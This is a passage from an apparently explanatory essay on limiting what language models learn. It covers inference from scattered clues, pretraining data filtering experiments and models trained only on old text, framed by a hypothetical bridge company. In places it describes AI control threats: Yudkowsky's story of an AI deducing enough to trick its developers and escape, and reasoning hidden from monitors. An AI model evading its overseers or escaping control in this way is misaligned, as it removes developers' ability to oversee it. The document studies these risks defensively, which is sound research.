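| Functions | Inputs and outputs of 19 functions with random names | The formula for each function | GPT-3.5 could write most of the simple formulas in code, and did well even on some with large constants, such as x + 883, but it struggled with more complex ones |
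| Mixture of Functions | Inputs and outputs from two unnamed functions | Which two of five functions produced them | Better than the baseline but poor overall |
| Parity Learning | Whether sums of hidden 0s and 1s were odd or even | The value of each hidden variable | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80% |

The Coins result is statistically the most striking because each training document contained only one flip, and telling a 70% coin from an 80% coin with 90% confidence takes at least about 122 flips. The model had to combine evidence from many documents that were almost worthless individually. A reviewer reading the documents one at a time would have had no reason to remove any of them.

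The data processing inequality limits how much a model can infer from its inputs, and GPT-3.5 inferred much less than that limit allows. When the hidden city was Ankara, it answered Istanbul, even if the training data included distances to nearby Turkish cities that were enough to rule Istanbul out. GPT-4 came closer to the limit. Its average distance error was about 180 km, compared with about 280 km for GPT-3.5, and it made better inferences on all four tasks that the researchers tried on both models.

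The experiment's design also made the task easier. The researchers told the model in a standing instruction that the codes stood for real cities, deliberately chose famous ones, and gave it 5,045 examples about each. In ordinary training data, the clues would be rarer and mixed with irrelevant text. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to show the ability in situations that mattered for safety. They added that the diversity of ordinary training data might help a model as well as hinder it.

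The researchers also tried putting up to 200 of the training examples in GPT-3.5's prompt instead of fine-tuning on them. GPT-3.5 then did no better than the baseline on Locations, Coins or Parity Learning. This suggests that the fine-tuned models had worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the problem when asked. The result is weak evidence about what current models can infer from a prompt, because the researchers did not let GPT-3.5 reason in writing. A system that can write out its steps or run a short program can use simple geometry to find where the distance rings cross in the Locations task.

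### Recognising a concept or reconstructing it

A model that identifies City 50337 as Paris already had a great deal of information about Paris and lacked only the link between the code and the city. A company that filters politics out of pretraining hopes the model will not even have a concept of the minister to link other information to.

In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found evidence that this difference matters. They repeated Locations, Functions and two tasks about risky behaviour on Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model. In many cases, fine-tuning had in effect added one constant vector, a fixed list of numbers, to the model's internal activity, which steered the model towards a general concept such as caution. Training such a vector directly produced the same surprising inferences. Their hypothesis, which they call "fuzzy",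 is that the original model already represents the concept and fine-tuning finds a direction that points to it.

If they are right, the experiments are weaker evidence against filtering than they first appear. Fine-tuning can lead a model to infer Paris only if the model learned about Paris in pretraining. But the model could presumably build x + 883 from addition and a number, even if it had never seen that function in training, and a capable model might likewise assemble a missing concept from parts that the filter left in. None of these experiments tested whether a model can do this, since every model in them was pretrained on unfiltered data.

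The effect also depends on details of training that seem unimportant. When Wang and colleagues let fine-tuning adjust all of Gemma's layers, it largely failed to infer the hidden city in the Locations task or the hidden function in the Functions task. When they restricted the changes to a single layer, it often succeeded on Functions and sometimes on Locations. Every method failed on a task about reporting a hidden trigger for risky behaviour. If a developer runs one such test and the model infers nothing, the choice of settings could easily be the reason.

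In a different experiment, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025, *Out-of-Context Abduction*) gave GPT-4o general facts in training and the clue later, in the prompt. They trained it on 300 questions and answers about fictitious chatbots. Pangolin always replied in German, Albatross gave only wrong yes-or-no answers, and Axolotl used words that begin with vowels. The training data described these habits but never showed an example. They then placed sample replies in the prompt as if the model had written them, and asked the model for its name.

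After at least one German reply, GPT-4o called itself Pangolin at least 84% of the time, up from 49% with no replies. It did not reliably identify the other two, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none. One success in three is weak evidence, but the test matches how a deployed system would piece together withheld information, using background from training and a hint from the task. The bridge assistant might have a general description of how ministries approve projects, then receive a specification with an unusual deadline that fits only one ministry.

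Imran and colleagues also trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words that begin with vowels. A model previously trained on the description of Axolotl reached 50% after four stages, while a model without that training took seven. The description had made the behaviour easier to learn, even though the later training data never mentioned Axolotl.

Inference is harder when it takes more steps. *Out-of-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Shaki, La Malfa and colleagues) gave models statements such as *a < b* and *b < c* only during training, then tested them on whether *a < c*. Performance changed with the complexity of the task. By March 2026, however, new results showed that recent models can combine two or three separately learned facts without writing anything down. *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs* (Evans, 2026) describes these results as a notable update on earlier work and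 gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. To answer immediately, a model has to get from Swift to 1989 and from 1989 to Camilo José Cela, and a monitor that reads its output will not find the intermediate step.

Evans also lists a case in which a model learned to choose risky options in financial decisions. The training data never contained the word "risk", so a filter that searched for it would have let every document through, yet the model afterwards described itself as risk-loving.

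Models don't always make good use of structure they find in a prompt, either. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (February 2026) tested whether GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two smaller models from the same families could apply a structure learned from examples in the prompt. They mostly did better than open-weight models, particularly when the structure was a simple line, but none solved the task completely. These failures are a reason to doubt that inference is easy, but the four models are already more than a year old, and a safety argument could not rely on newer systems failing in the same way.

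### Physics from a falling apple

*That Alien Message* (Yudkowsky, 2008) gives a famous, extreme example of how much a system far more capable than these might infer. In the story, stars across the sky begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second to Earth. The message stops after 4,194,304 bits, about a month and a half. It turns out to be something like a picture, and another arrives ten years later. Over decades, a human civilisation full of people as intelligent as Einstein works out the physics of the universe that sent the pictures, then learns enough about the senders to trick them and escape their control. The humans represent an AI, and the senders represent developers who think they have given it very little information.

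Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein used evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. He accepts that inference has a limit, since one more bit cannot be expected to eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a fact carries no information about it. But he thinks people wrongly assume that a limit must be low. Twenty bits were enough to locate a city, and four million could in principle distinguish between more hypotheses than anybody could write down.

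The most detailed reply is a 2023 essay by the pseudonymous computational physicist titotal. It argues that a few frames fit far too many theories. The first frames rule out many theories, and a system might infer from them that objects exist in three dimensions and accelerate as they fall. Each later frame adds less because it mostly repeats the earlier ones.

Two falling apples look like evidence against Newton's law of gravitation, because they fall side by side at the same rate and show no sign of attracting each other. By titotal's estimate, the force between two apples half a metre apart is about two trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build a special balance with a 160 kg ball and shield it from draughts. A system that can only watch cannot isolate the attraction in this way.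 It would also have simpler explanations for what it saw, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship or that the ground pulls on everything equally.

Near the end, titotal reveals that the essay's pictures of an apple and some grass are computer graphics, made with software that contains no theory of gravity. A system that confidently deduced general relativity from the pictures would have been wrong about the world they came from.

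Yudkowsky and titotal are partly answering different questions. Yudkowsky asks whether the system would consider general relativity after three frames, and titotal asks whether it would have good reason to believe it, so both answers could be right. They also assume different resources. Yudkowsky's upper limit comes from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer program could express, gives more weight to shorter ones and updates on the evidence. This takes infinite computing power. It needs no prior facts about the world, only a preference for simplicity, and he thinks the laws of physics are simple enough for that preference to help a great deal. titotal allows the system unlimited mathematics, but no information beyond the frames and no experiments, and argues that simplicity would favour the wrong theories.

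For a safety argument, titotal has the better case about what a system could justifiably conclude from three frames, but this should reassure the bridge company only slightly. A preference for simple theories might help a system find a law of physics, but it can't help it pick one politician out of sixteen, so a system really can be unable to infer names. Language models, however, have limited computing power and enormous background knowledge, nearly the reverse of Yudkowsky's ideal reasoner. They don't need to deduce gravity from an apple, because their training text explains it. The greater risk to the company is a model that already has the map and so needs only three distances.

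The company could try to measure what its library reveals. Mutual information is hard to estimate for data as complex as text, but Xu and colleagues show that usable information can be estimated with statistical guarantees once the set of predictors is fixed. In practice, the company could train the best models available to guess a withheld fact from the filtered files, over many cases where it knows the answer, and check whether they do better than chance. If they do, the filtered files still reveal something about the fact. If they don't, the result covers only the predictors the company tried. The best predictor in a larger set is at least as good as the best in any smaller set it contains, and may be much better, so the company would have to repeat the test with each new generation of models, even if the files had not changed.

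## Filtering a subject out of the training data

The most direct way to test a filter is to train one model on all the text and another on the filtered text, then compare them. Several groups have done this since 2025. They chose subjects in biology and medicine rather than politics, and they mostly worried about misuse. A criminal who downloads a model's weights gets less help from it if it never learned the dangerous subject. Drexler worried more about what the system itself might do, but his argument also depends on a model that lacks a subject and still does useful work.

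Researchers can't publish tests of dangerous knowledge, so they measure *proxy knowledge*, which is harmless knowledge that stands in for the dangerous kind.

### A keyword list and a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models from scratch to test whether filtering their training data could prevent them from learning biology related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights). The main training set contained about 410 million English web documents, or 500 billion tokens.

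The researchers first built a keyword list by using a larger language model to extract technical terms from about 15,000 scientific papers on the subject. 6,178 terms remained after further checks. A program then searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled documents to identify texts that were actually about the subject. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and deleted everything the keyword list flagged, 8.42% of the pretraining documents.

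In a test on labelled documents, the keyword list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but only 44% of those it flagged were about it. The 98% doesn't measure how often the list misses a web page that discusses the subject in plain words, because all the web pages in the test came from pages the list had already flagged. The other relevant documents were scientific papers and versions of them that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. If the bridge company used a list of ministers and parties, it would likewise miss a page that mentions only "the man who signs off our bridges".

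Filtering needs little computing power. It added 0.83% to the computation for one model, even when the researchers used the classifier throughout training. Developers still filter less than they could. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), Beam's developer removed explicit content and unnecessary personal data from the pretraining text but postponed filters for specific harms.

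### What the filtered models lacked

O'Brien and colleagues measured proxy knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public set of four-option biology questions. Random guessing scores 25%, but they found that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a harder version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and they compared the probability it gave to each answer.

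| Test | No filter | Keyword list only | Keyword list, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy knowledge, multiple choice | 43.0% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| Proxy knowledge, each answer scored separately | 36.3% | 24.4% | 25.7% |
| General ability, average of four tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.4% |

General ability hardly changed, even though the keyword list had removed a lot of harmless biology. On the test of proxy knowledge, the filtered models did no better than chance when the researchers scored each answer separately, but on multiple choice they kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. They may have been using general tricks for multiple-choice tests, which the researchers suspected when a similar gap appeared in another of their experiments. Or they may have known enough to recognise an answer that they couldn't have produced. A company would have to find out which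 explanation is right before claiming that its model has no information about a subject.

### Teaching the subject back

A model that has only learned to suppress some knowledge usually recovers it after a little retraining. O'Brien and colleagues retrained their models on papers about the withheld subject for up to 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted relearning it throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much retraining as models with safeguards added after pretraining. Further training on unrelated text, which companies do routinely, didn't restore the knowledge.

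This is strong evidence that the filter kept out much of the knowledge, because the model had to learn the subject during retraining instead of recovering what it had already learned. The researchers caution that 300 million tokens is not a large amount in absolute terms. They think good text on a subject may be harder to obtain than the computing power to train on it.

Their open-book test matters more for Drexler's argument. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of scientific papers, each meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it. Both the filtered models and the unfiltered model answered well when the abstract was in the prompt.

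In one way, this result is what Drexler hoped for. The models did not know a subject but could still learn it from a document, so their ability to learn was separate from their knowledge. The result also confirms that filtering the training data does not restrict what a model reads later, such as a newspaper article that an engineer pastes in.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could use this to its advantage by filtering a subject out of its model, keeping that subject in a database, and connecting the database only for users it trusts. The database would resemble the external stores of knowledge that Drexler expects. The researchers could also stop a filtered model from using the abstracts by adding a safeguard that scrambles its internal activity on the topic. No combination of defences they tried held up when the model was both retrained and given text on the subject.

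### Anthropic's smaller effect

Anthropic researchers ran a similar experiment with a wider subject, information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered the pretraining text for a model of "medium" size, and its score on four-option questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing scores 25%, they describe this as a relative reduction of 33%:

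$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 0.33$$

Tests of prose, code and general knowledge showed no significant drop. By the same formula, the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed about 42% of the measured knowledge on multiple-choice questions, and all of it when each answer was scored separately.

The three-point difference is well outside the margin of error, but it is hard to say how much knowledge it represents. The unfiltered model had less than nine points to lose. The questions came from the same public collection as WMDP-Bio, where picking the longest answer gives a much higher score than this model's overall score.

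The experiment is more informative about how hard it is to choose a classifier. Anthropic had no labelled documents, so the researchers asked a language model to write harmful and harmless examples. They tested every classifier on these except the simplest, which searched for listed names. The best was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions about what to flag. It scored 0.96 on a scale that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. A much smaller model that they had trained for the job scored 0.94.

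Running Sonnet on the whole training set was too expensive, so the researchers used it to check what the small classifier had flagged. Models trained on the data filtered this way did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Filtering with the small classifier alone worked better. Chen and colleagues suggest the reason is that real web pages differed too much from the invented examples. A bridge company that tested its politics filter on invented news stories could easily make the same mistake.

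### Removing words instead of documents

One document can mix several subjects. A page about growing vegetables in water, for example, may mention foodborne illness in a single clause. A document filter has to keep or delete the whole page, but a token filter can remove just the clause. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used token filtering to try to remove medicine while preserving biology, the subject closest to it.

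Of the two token-filtering methods tested, one lets the model read the medical tokens but stops it from learning to predict them, and the other replaces them with a placeholder. When token filtering and document filtering reduced medical knowledge equally, token filtering did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology. The bridge company could use token filtering to remove the signatures from its building codes and keep the engineering. A placeholder would still give the model a small clue by showing where a name had been.

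Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and expressed the effect as a slowdown in computing power. Suppose a filtered model took an amount of computation $C$ to train and ended with a loss $L$ on medical text, where loss measures how badly a model predicts each next token. Let $C_0(L)$ be the computation that would bring an unfiltered model to the same loss. The slowdown is

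$$S=\frac{C}{C_0(L)}.$$

For the largest models, $S$ was about 30 with document filtering and more than 7,000 when placeholders replaced the medical tokens. So the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation.

Loss falls slowly as computation grows, so a 7,000-fold slowdown doesn't mean the filtered model had one seven-thousandth of the knowledge. If loss fell with the 0.05 power of computation, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would make it about 56% higher, and a 30-fold slowdown about 19% higher. The filtered models did score near chance on questions from two sets of medical exams, so filtering did remove knowledge. They also kept answering when they lacked the relevant knowledge. One reply began "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria". An assistant that lacks knowledge can also be dangerous if people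 rely on its answers.

Document filtering also made it harder to train a model to decline only medical questions. When Rathi and Radford tried this, the document-filtered model declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with placeholders declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without declining other questions notably more often. They think the placeholder model had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones.

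The researchers' best token classifier disagreed with the reference labels about 11% of the time, and when they flipped further labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by deleting anything even slightly suspicious. That works if there is enough computing power and enough other text to learn from, but it weakens the model in every subject. Some text may also improve a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine, much as hints about distances revealed an unnamed city. Better labels won't solve this problem, because the classifier looks for text about medicine.

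### French from English web pages

A model can learn something about a subject from the small amount of text that a filter misses. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu et al., 2019) describes GPT-2, an early language model trained on 40 GB of text from about eight million web pages. GPT-2 learned some basic French even though its developers had filtered out pages that weren't in English.

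GPT-2 learned some French from English pages that happened to contain it. On one page, a speaker says that he is not the cleverest man in the world, then adds "Je ne suis pas un imbecile", followed by a translation in brackets. On another, someone complains about the word "perfume" and prefers the French "parfum". A filter that judges whole pages would correctly classify both as English. Similarly, the bridge company's assistant could learn about politics from scattered remarks in the company's inquiry reports.

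### Five million leftover tokens

Suppose that 0.1% of a training set of 500 billion tokens concerns some subject, and that a filter catches 99% of it. The filter leaves

$$500\ \text{billion}\times 0.001\times 0.01 = 5\ \text{million tokens},$$

about as much text as fifteen copies of *Moby-Dick*. If it catches 98%, it leaves ten million.

GPT-2's example suggests that the five million tokens in the calculation could be plenty. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* reports that GPT-2's filter left about 10 MB of French, or 2.5 million tokens at roughly four bytes per token. That is half as many as in the calculation, but the French was also less diluted. It made up about one part in 4,000 of the training text, while the five million tokens would be one part in 100,000.

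French is probably easier to learn from fragments than most subjects. Its common words and rules appear in almost every sentence, many of its words resemble English ones, and some of the fragments came with translations. A technical subject also has recurring vocabulary and general ideas, but it has thousands of separate facts that may each appear on only a few pages.

Experiments on retraining filtered models have had mixed results. In *DETER*, described below, a filtered model with about one billion parameters needed only 100,000 tokens of medical papers to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* still resisted retraining after 300 million tokens on the withheld subject. The results differ partly because *DETER* measured how well the model predicted text, while *Deep Ignorance* used test questions. A model can get much better at predicting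 medical papers by learning how they are written, but answering a test question usually requires knowing a particular fact. Retraining also supplies text on the subject all at once, whereas text the filter missed is scattered through the rest of the training data.

Five million tokens are therefore probably enough for a model to learn the language of a subject and its most common ideas, but not most of its details. If a fact appeared on a hundred pages and the filter missed pages at random, about one page would survive. But filters don't miss pages at random. All hundred might avoid the keywords in the same way, and the model would then learn the fact as if there had been no filter. A few surviving pages could be enough for a model to learn the name of a transport minister.

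The amount of material a filter misses may also matter more than the percentage it catches. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which the number of planted documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If the same is true of documents that a filter misses, larger training sets need better filters. On the assumptions above, a filter would miss 150 million tokens of the subject in a training set of 15 trillion, and it would have to catch about 99.97% of the subject to reduce that to five million.

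Larger models may also learn more from whatever material on the subject the filter misses. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found in experiments that sufficiently large models extracted useful information even from very noisy data. When text is scarce, developers may also train a model on the same text several times, including any pages the filter missed.

The best contrary evidence comes from Rathi and Radford's experiments, in which filtering became more effective as models grew. Unfiltered models gained more from extra computation than filtered ones, so the gap between them kept widening up to 1.8 billion parameters. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few examples that the filter misses. Nobody has published a test at the size where they think this might happen.

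### Confining a subject to removable parameters

Because no filter catches everything, some researchers have tried to limit what a model learns from the text a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues let the model train on the unwanted subject, but try to control where in the network it stores that knowledge.

Developers reserve a small part of the network before training starts. When the model trains on a text labelled as belonging to the subject, only the reserved part changes. When it trains on a text labelled as safe, they switch the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. On unlabelled text, the whole network trains normally. After training, they set the reserved part to zero.

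The advantage is that once the reserved part starts to specialise, unlabelled documents on the subject also mostly change that part, and the developers delete what it learned from them along with the rest. The researchers tested this on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. They left 20% of the Spanish, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it, a leak of about 0.7%. At that rate, the five million leftover tokens would have the effect of about 34,000.

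That rate comes from a model with 64 million parameters, so it is only suggestive. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. In a more realistic test, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, removed biology from it, and compared it with models trained on filtered text. Their model knew less biology at any given level of general ability, but training took about 5% or 6% more computation. The model needed 92 million tokens to relearn biology, the same as a model trained with a strict filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental topics. A model treated with a standard unlearning method needed only 13 million.

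One training run also produces two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without, so a company could keep the full version for trusted users. The researchers expect the reduced version to have the same weakness as a filtered model when someone puts information about the subject in its context.

This method gives up one attraction of Drexler's argument, that nobody has to look inside the network. The developers have trained the model on the subject, so their claim that it lacks the knowledge depends on the part they deleted having contained that knowledge. They can test this by questioning and retraining the model, but they can no longer settle it by auditing the training files.

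### Training against a subject

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi take the opposite approach and use some of the filtered text in training. They first removed the most medical documents from a training set until they had cut 20% of the tokens. They then trained on the remaining text as usual, but after every 50 steps they added one step to make the model worse at predicting the most clearly medical documents.

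They measured how many tokens of medical papers each model needed in later training to match an unfiltered model's predictions:

| Model size | Filtering alone | Filtering and suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million parameters | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

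The ratio grows quickly, and general ability changed little, though the models got somewhat worse at biology. The protection is still small in absolute terms. Even for the largest model, 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01% of its pretraining data, and every method in the study failed within the amount of retraining tested.

Mistakes by the classifier also do more harm here. The model learns as usual from any medical document the classifier misses, and if the classifier wrongly flags a useful document, the model may lose that document and also train against its content.

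Suppression fits the information argument even less well than confinement. The medical text is an information input because it shapes the weights, and the data processing inequality doesn't guarantee that the weights lack its content. If the bridge company trained its assistant to make the minister's name unlikely, the assistant might give fifteen of the sixteen politicians about equal odds and one almost none. Anyone who compared the odds could then work out who the minister was. Suppression may work well against someone trying to retrain a model, but it doesn't remove the information.

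### Proxies and small models

All these experiments test a weaker claim than a safety argument needs. A model that fails questions about biology or medicine may lack facts, but a harmful plan also takes skills that the questions don't cover. Rathi and Radford, Shilov and colleagues, and Glarou and Jaggi relied heavily on how well models predict text, which is even weaker evidence of what a model can do with a subject.

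Proxy scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues added documents with deliberately false biology to the training set, expecting this to reduce the filtered models' knowledge further, but the models' scores on the proxy questions often rose. The researchers suspect that the text's resemblance to real biology helped the models exploit patterns in the questions.

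Filtering seems to work on some kinds of content and not others. Other researchers have removed toxic text from training data and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference is between precise scientific facts, which come from a small set of documents that developers can remove, and tendencies, such as rudeness or a willingness to go along with harmful requests, which don't depend on precise knowledge and can arise from almost any kind of text. If this explanation is right, the bridge company could probably keep its assistant from learning most details of election law. It would have much less success preventing the assistant from developing a general sense of how to please powerful people, which it could pick up from novels or office emails.

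The models were also small and weak by current standards. The largest with a published size had 6.9 billion parameters, and Anthropic did not give a size for its own. O'Brien and colleagues did not train theirs to follow instructions, and none of the experiments tested whether a filtered model could rebuild a missing subject through long written reasoning. A stronger model might be able to work out the missing material from what the filter leaves in, even if a small model can't.

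The cleanest way to check a filter would be to train a leading model twice, once with the subject in the training data and once without it. Developing such a model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies are likely to pay for a second run just for this test.

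## How withheld information leaks into training: models with a historical cutoff

Drexler's fifth premise, that developers can control a system's inputs, is hard to test by withholding a subject like politics, because the subject has no exact boundary. A date is much more precise. Whether a page was printed by the end of 1930 has a definite answer, so training a model only on text from before a date is a clean test of whether developers can keep information out. The builders of these models also want the restriction to hold, because many of them study forecasting or history, and a forecast is worthless if the model has already read about the outcome.

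Leaks of later text are easy to recognise, since a model with a 1930 cutoff shouldn't be able to name the president in 1936. It might reason from the newspapers of 1930 that another European war was coming, but it couldn't deduce the names of the laws that Franklin Roosevelt would sign. A detailed and correct answer about events after the cutoff almost always means that the training data included a later document.

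Several groups have built such models. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes one for pre-1918 Polish and lists others with cutoffs from 1913 to 2024. The best evidence about leakage comes from two English models, talkie and TypewriterLM.

### talkie and President Roosevelt

talkie has 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, report that they trained it on 260 billion tokens from books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because American copyright has expired on works up to then. They also built a classifier that looked for anachronistic runs of words, and used it to filter out whole documents.

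The filter missed some text from after the cutoff. An earlier 7-billion-parameter version had clearly learned about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the full model had also learned some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. In a published example, talkie correctly named Roosevelt as president in 1936 and listed three of his laws. But it dated the Agricultural Adjustment Act to 1935, two years after Congress passed it. One might expect such mistakes from a model that had learned from a few stray pages.

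But when asked whether a second world war was coming, talkie answered no, because "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away", according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*. A tester who asked only that question would have concluded that the cutoff had worked.

The restriction left much of the model's ability intact. Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a "modern twin" that had the same design and the same amount of training computation but learned from web pages. On average talkie did worse, but about half of the gap disappeared when they dropped questions that would have made no sense in 1930. Talkie could also learn a little about things its training text never mentioned. When given sample Python programs and a cipher's encoding function, it wrote the decoding function by changing a plus sign to a minus, though all the programs it got right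 were very simple. Drexler wanted roughly this kind of model, one that lacks certain knowledge but can still learn.

### TypewriterLM's precautions

Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) were stricter in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters and a cutoff of 1913, on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 onwards, nearly 98% of it from Harvard Library's scanned books. Their cleaning rules removed library stamps, catalogue numbers, notes about donors, web addresses, publishers' details and some editors' credits.

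They also built a new tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, from the old text. A ready-made one would have had a modern vocabulary.

Post-training was harder to restrict, because developers normally use questions and answers written by living people or modern models. Luo and colleagues instead took the answers from documents published before 1913. Every word and number in an answer had to come from the source passage, except for a short list of function words such as "the". Claude Opus wrote questions to fit the first 1,000 answers, and people checked the questions for later knowledge. The researchers then trained a copy of TypewriterLM to write the questions for a set of 287,860 pairs. They still used a language model, presumably a modern one, to judge which pairs were good enough to keep.

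### Surprise and recall

Luo and colleagues tested the cutoff with 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025. They first measured how much each description surprised the model. If the model gives a text the probability $p$, then

$$\text{surprise in bits per byte}=\frac{-\log_2 p}{\text{length of the text in bytes}}.$$

For the base version of TypewriterLM, average surprise rose from 1.24 bits per byte before the cutoff to 1.60 after it. A letter of English usually takes up one byte, so this is about 37 extra bits for a description of 100 letters. For the base version of talkie, average surprise rose from 1.14 to 1.61 bits per byte. For Llama 3.1, a modern model, it stayed roughly flat over the centuries.

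This test shows that the cutoffs had a real effect, but it detects leaks poorly. It averages over many events, so a few leaked facts barely change the result. Later descriptions also contain unfamiliar words, which a model with a 1913 cutoff would assign low probability to even in a sentence about cooking.

The researchers therefore also asked each model to explain an event and give its year. They dropped descriptions that contained a year, and events that Gemini, a modern model, couldn't explain and date correctly, which left 1,744. Gemini then marked the answers. Under the strict standard, an answer needed the right year and some correct information that wasn't in the question. The relaxed standard didn't require the year.

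| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled, strict / relaxed | Later events leaked, strict / relaxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, base | 1930 | 2.9% / 8.8% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
| talkie, after post-training | 1930 | 34.5% / 53.3% | 0.0% / 0.9% |
| TypewriterLM, base | 1913 | 0.9% / 6.1% | 0.0% / 0.4% |
| TypewriterLM, large question set | 1913 | 6.2% / 20.3% | 0.1% / 0.6% |
| TypewriterLM, small question set | 1913 | 3.6% / 20.5% | 0.0% / 0.3% |
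| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% / 13.5% | 0.0% / 0.2% |
| Mr. Chatterbox | 1899 | 0.2% / 1.2% | 0.0% / 0.1% |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1875 | 0.0% / 0.5% | 0.0% / 0.0% |

These rates are low. The worst strict result is one event in 1,168, and the worst relaxed result is about nine in 1,025. The filters worked quite well for studying the past.

In a safety argument, testing a weak or untuned model can make the filter look better than it is, because a model that recalls hardly anything will also leak hardly anything. TimeCapsuleLLM showed no leakage, but it also got no earlier events right under the strict standard. Another model from the same builders produced "Digitized by Google", a phrase from more than a century after its supposed cutoff, which questions about historical events would not have revealed. After post-training, talkie's leakage rate under the relaxed standard tripled, while its recall of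 earlier events rose sixfold. Post-training may have added some later facts, but it probably mostly made the model better at answering questions about what it had already learned.

Luo and colleagues add that later social attitudes may also have leaked, and that these are hard to detect. In an answer about 1918, an opinion that became common in 1950 may not stand out the way a wrong date does.

### How later text gets in

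Some of the leaks came from wrong dates. The cleaning rules were careful, but they used the date in Harvard's catalogue as the date of the volume itself. For a journal or other series, that date can be the year when the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* started in 1882, so a volume that described the new republic of Czecho-Slovakia passed the filter, and TypewriterLM could answer that the republic dated from 1918. An earlier version of the model could describe the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and Luo and colleagues traced this knowledge to a journal of the House of Representatives that began in 1789. They could not find the source of its answer about the founding of the International Labour Organization in 1919.

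Even a correctly dated book can contain later information if someone has added to it since. The Decoder gives the example of a 1925 book with a new preface in a 1960 edition. An editor's footnote can be harder to spot, because it may be a single modern sentence in the middle of an old page.

Libraries and scanning companies also add material, including the stamps and catalogue numbers that Luo and colleagues removed. Most of it is trivial, but a donor's note can include a date, and the phrase about Google refers to a company founded in 1998.

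Transcription software can add later information that isn't on the page. All of talkie's text came from paper, and conventional software makes so many mistakes that a model trained on its output gets only 30% of the performance it would get from human transcriptions with the same amount of computation. Simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. Transcription models that combine vision and language are more accurate, but Levine and colleagues found that these models inserted modern facts into the old text. The team is now building its own transcription system for historical text. Checking the date of every book would miss this kind of leak, because the modern fact appears only in the transcription.

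The tokenizer is also an input, and an easy one to overlook. It usually gives common words their own tokens and splits rare words into pieces, so its vocabulary reveals which words were common in the text it was built from. Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, point out that a tokenizer built from an entire scientific archive gives compact tokens to terms that became common only later. They therefore trained a separate tokenizer for every cutoff year from 2013 to 2025. They also removed later citations from the data that taught their models which papers were related, since a citation from 2020 reveals something about how people came to see a paper from 2014. If the bridge company filtered out every political page but used a tokenizer with a single token for the minister's surname, the model would still receive a very small amount of information about the minister.

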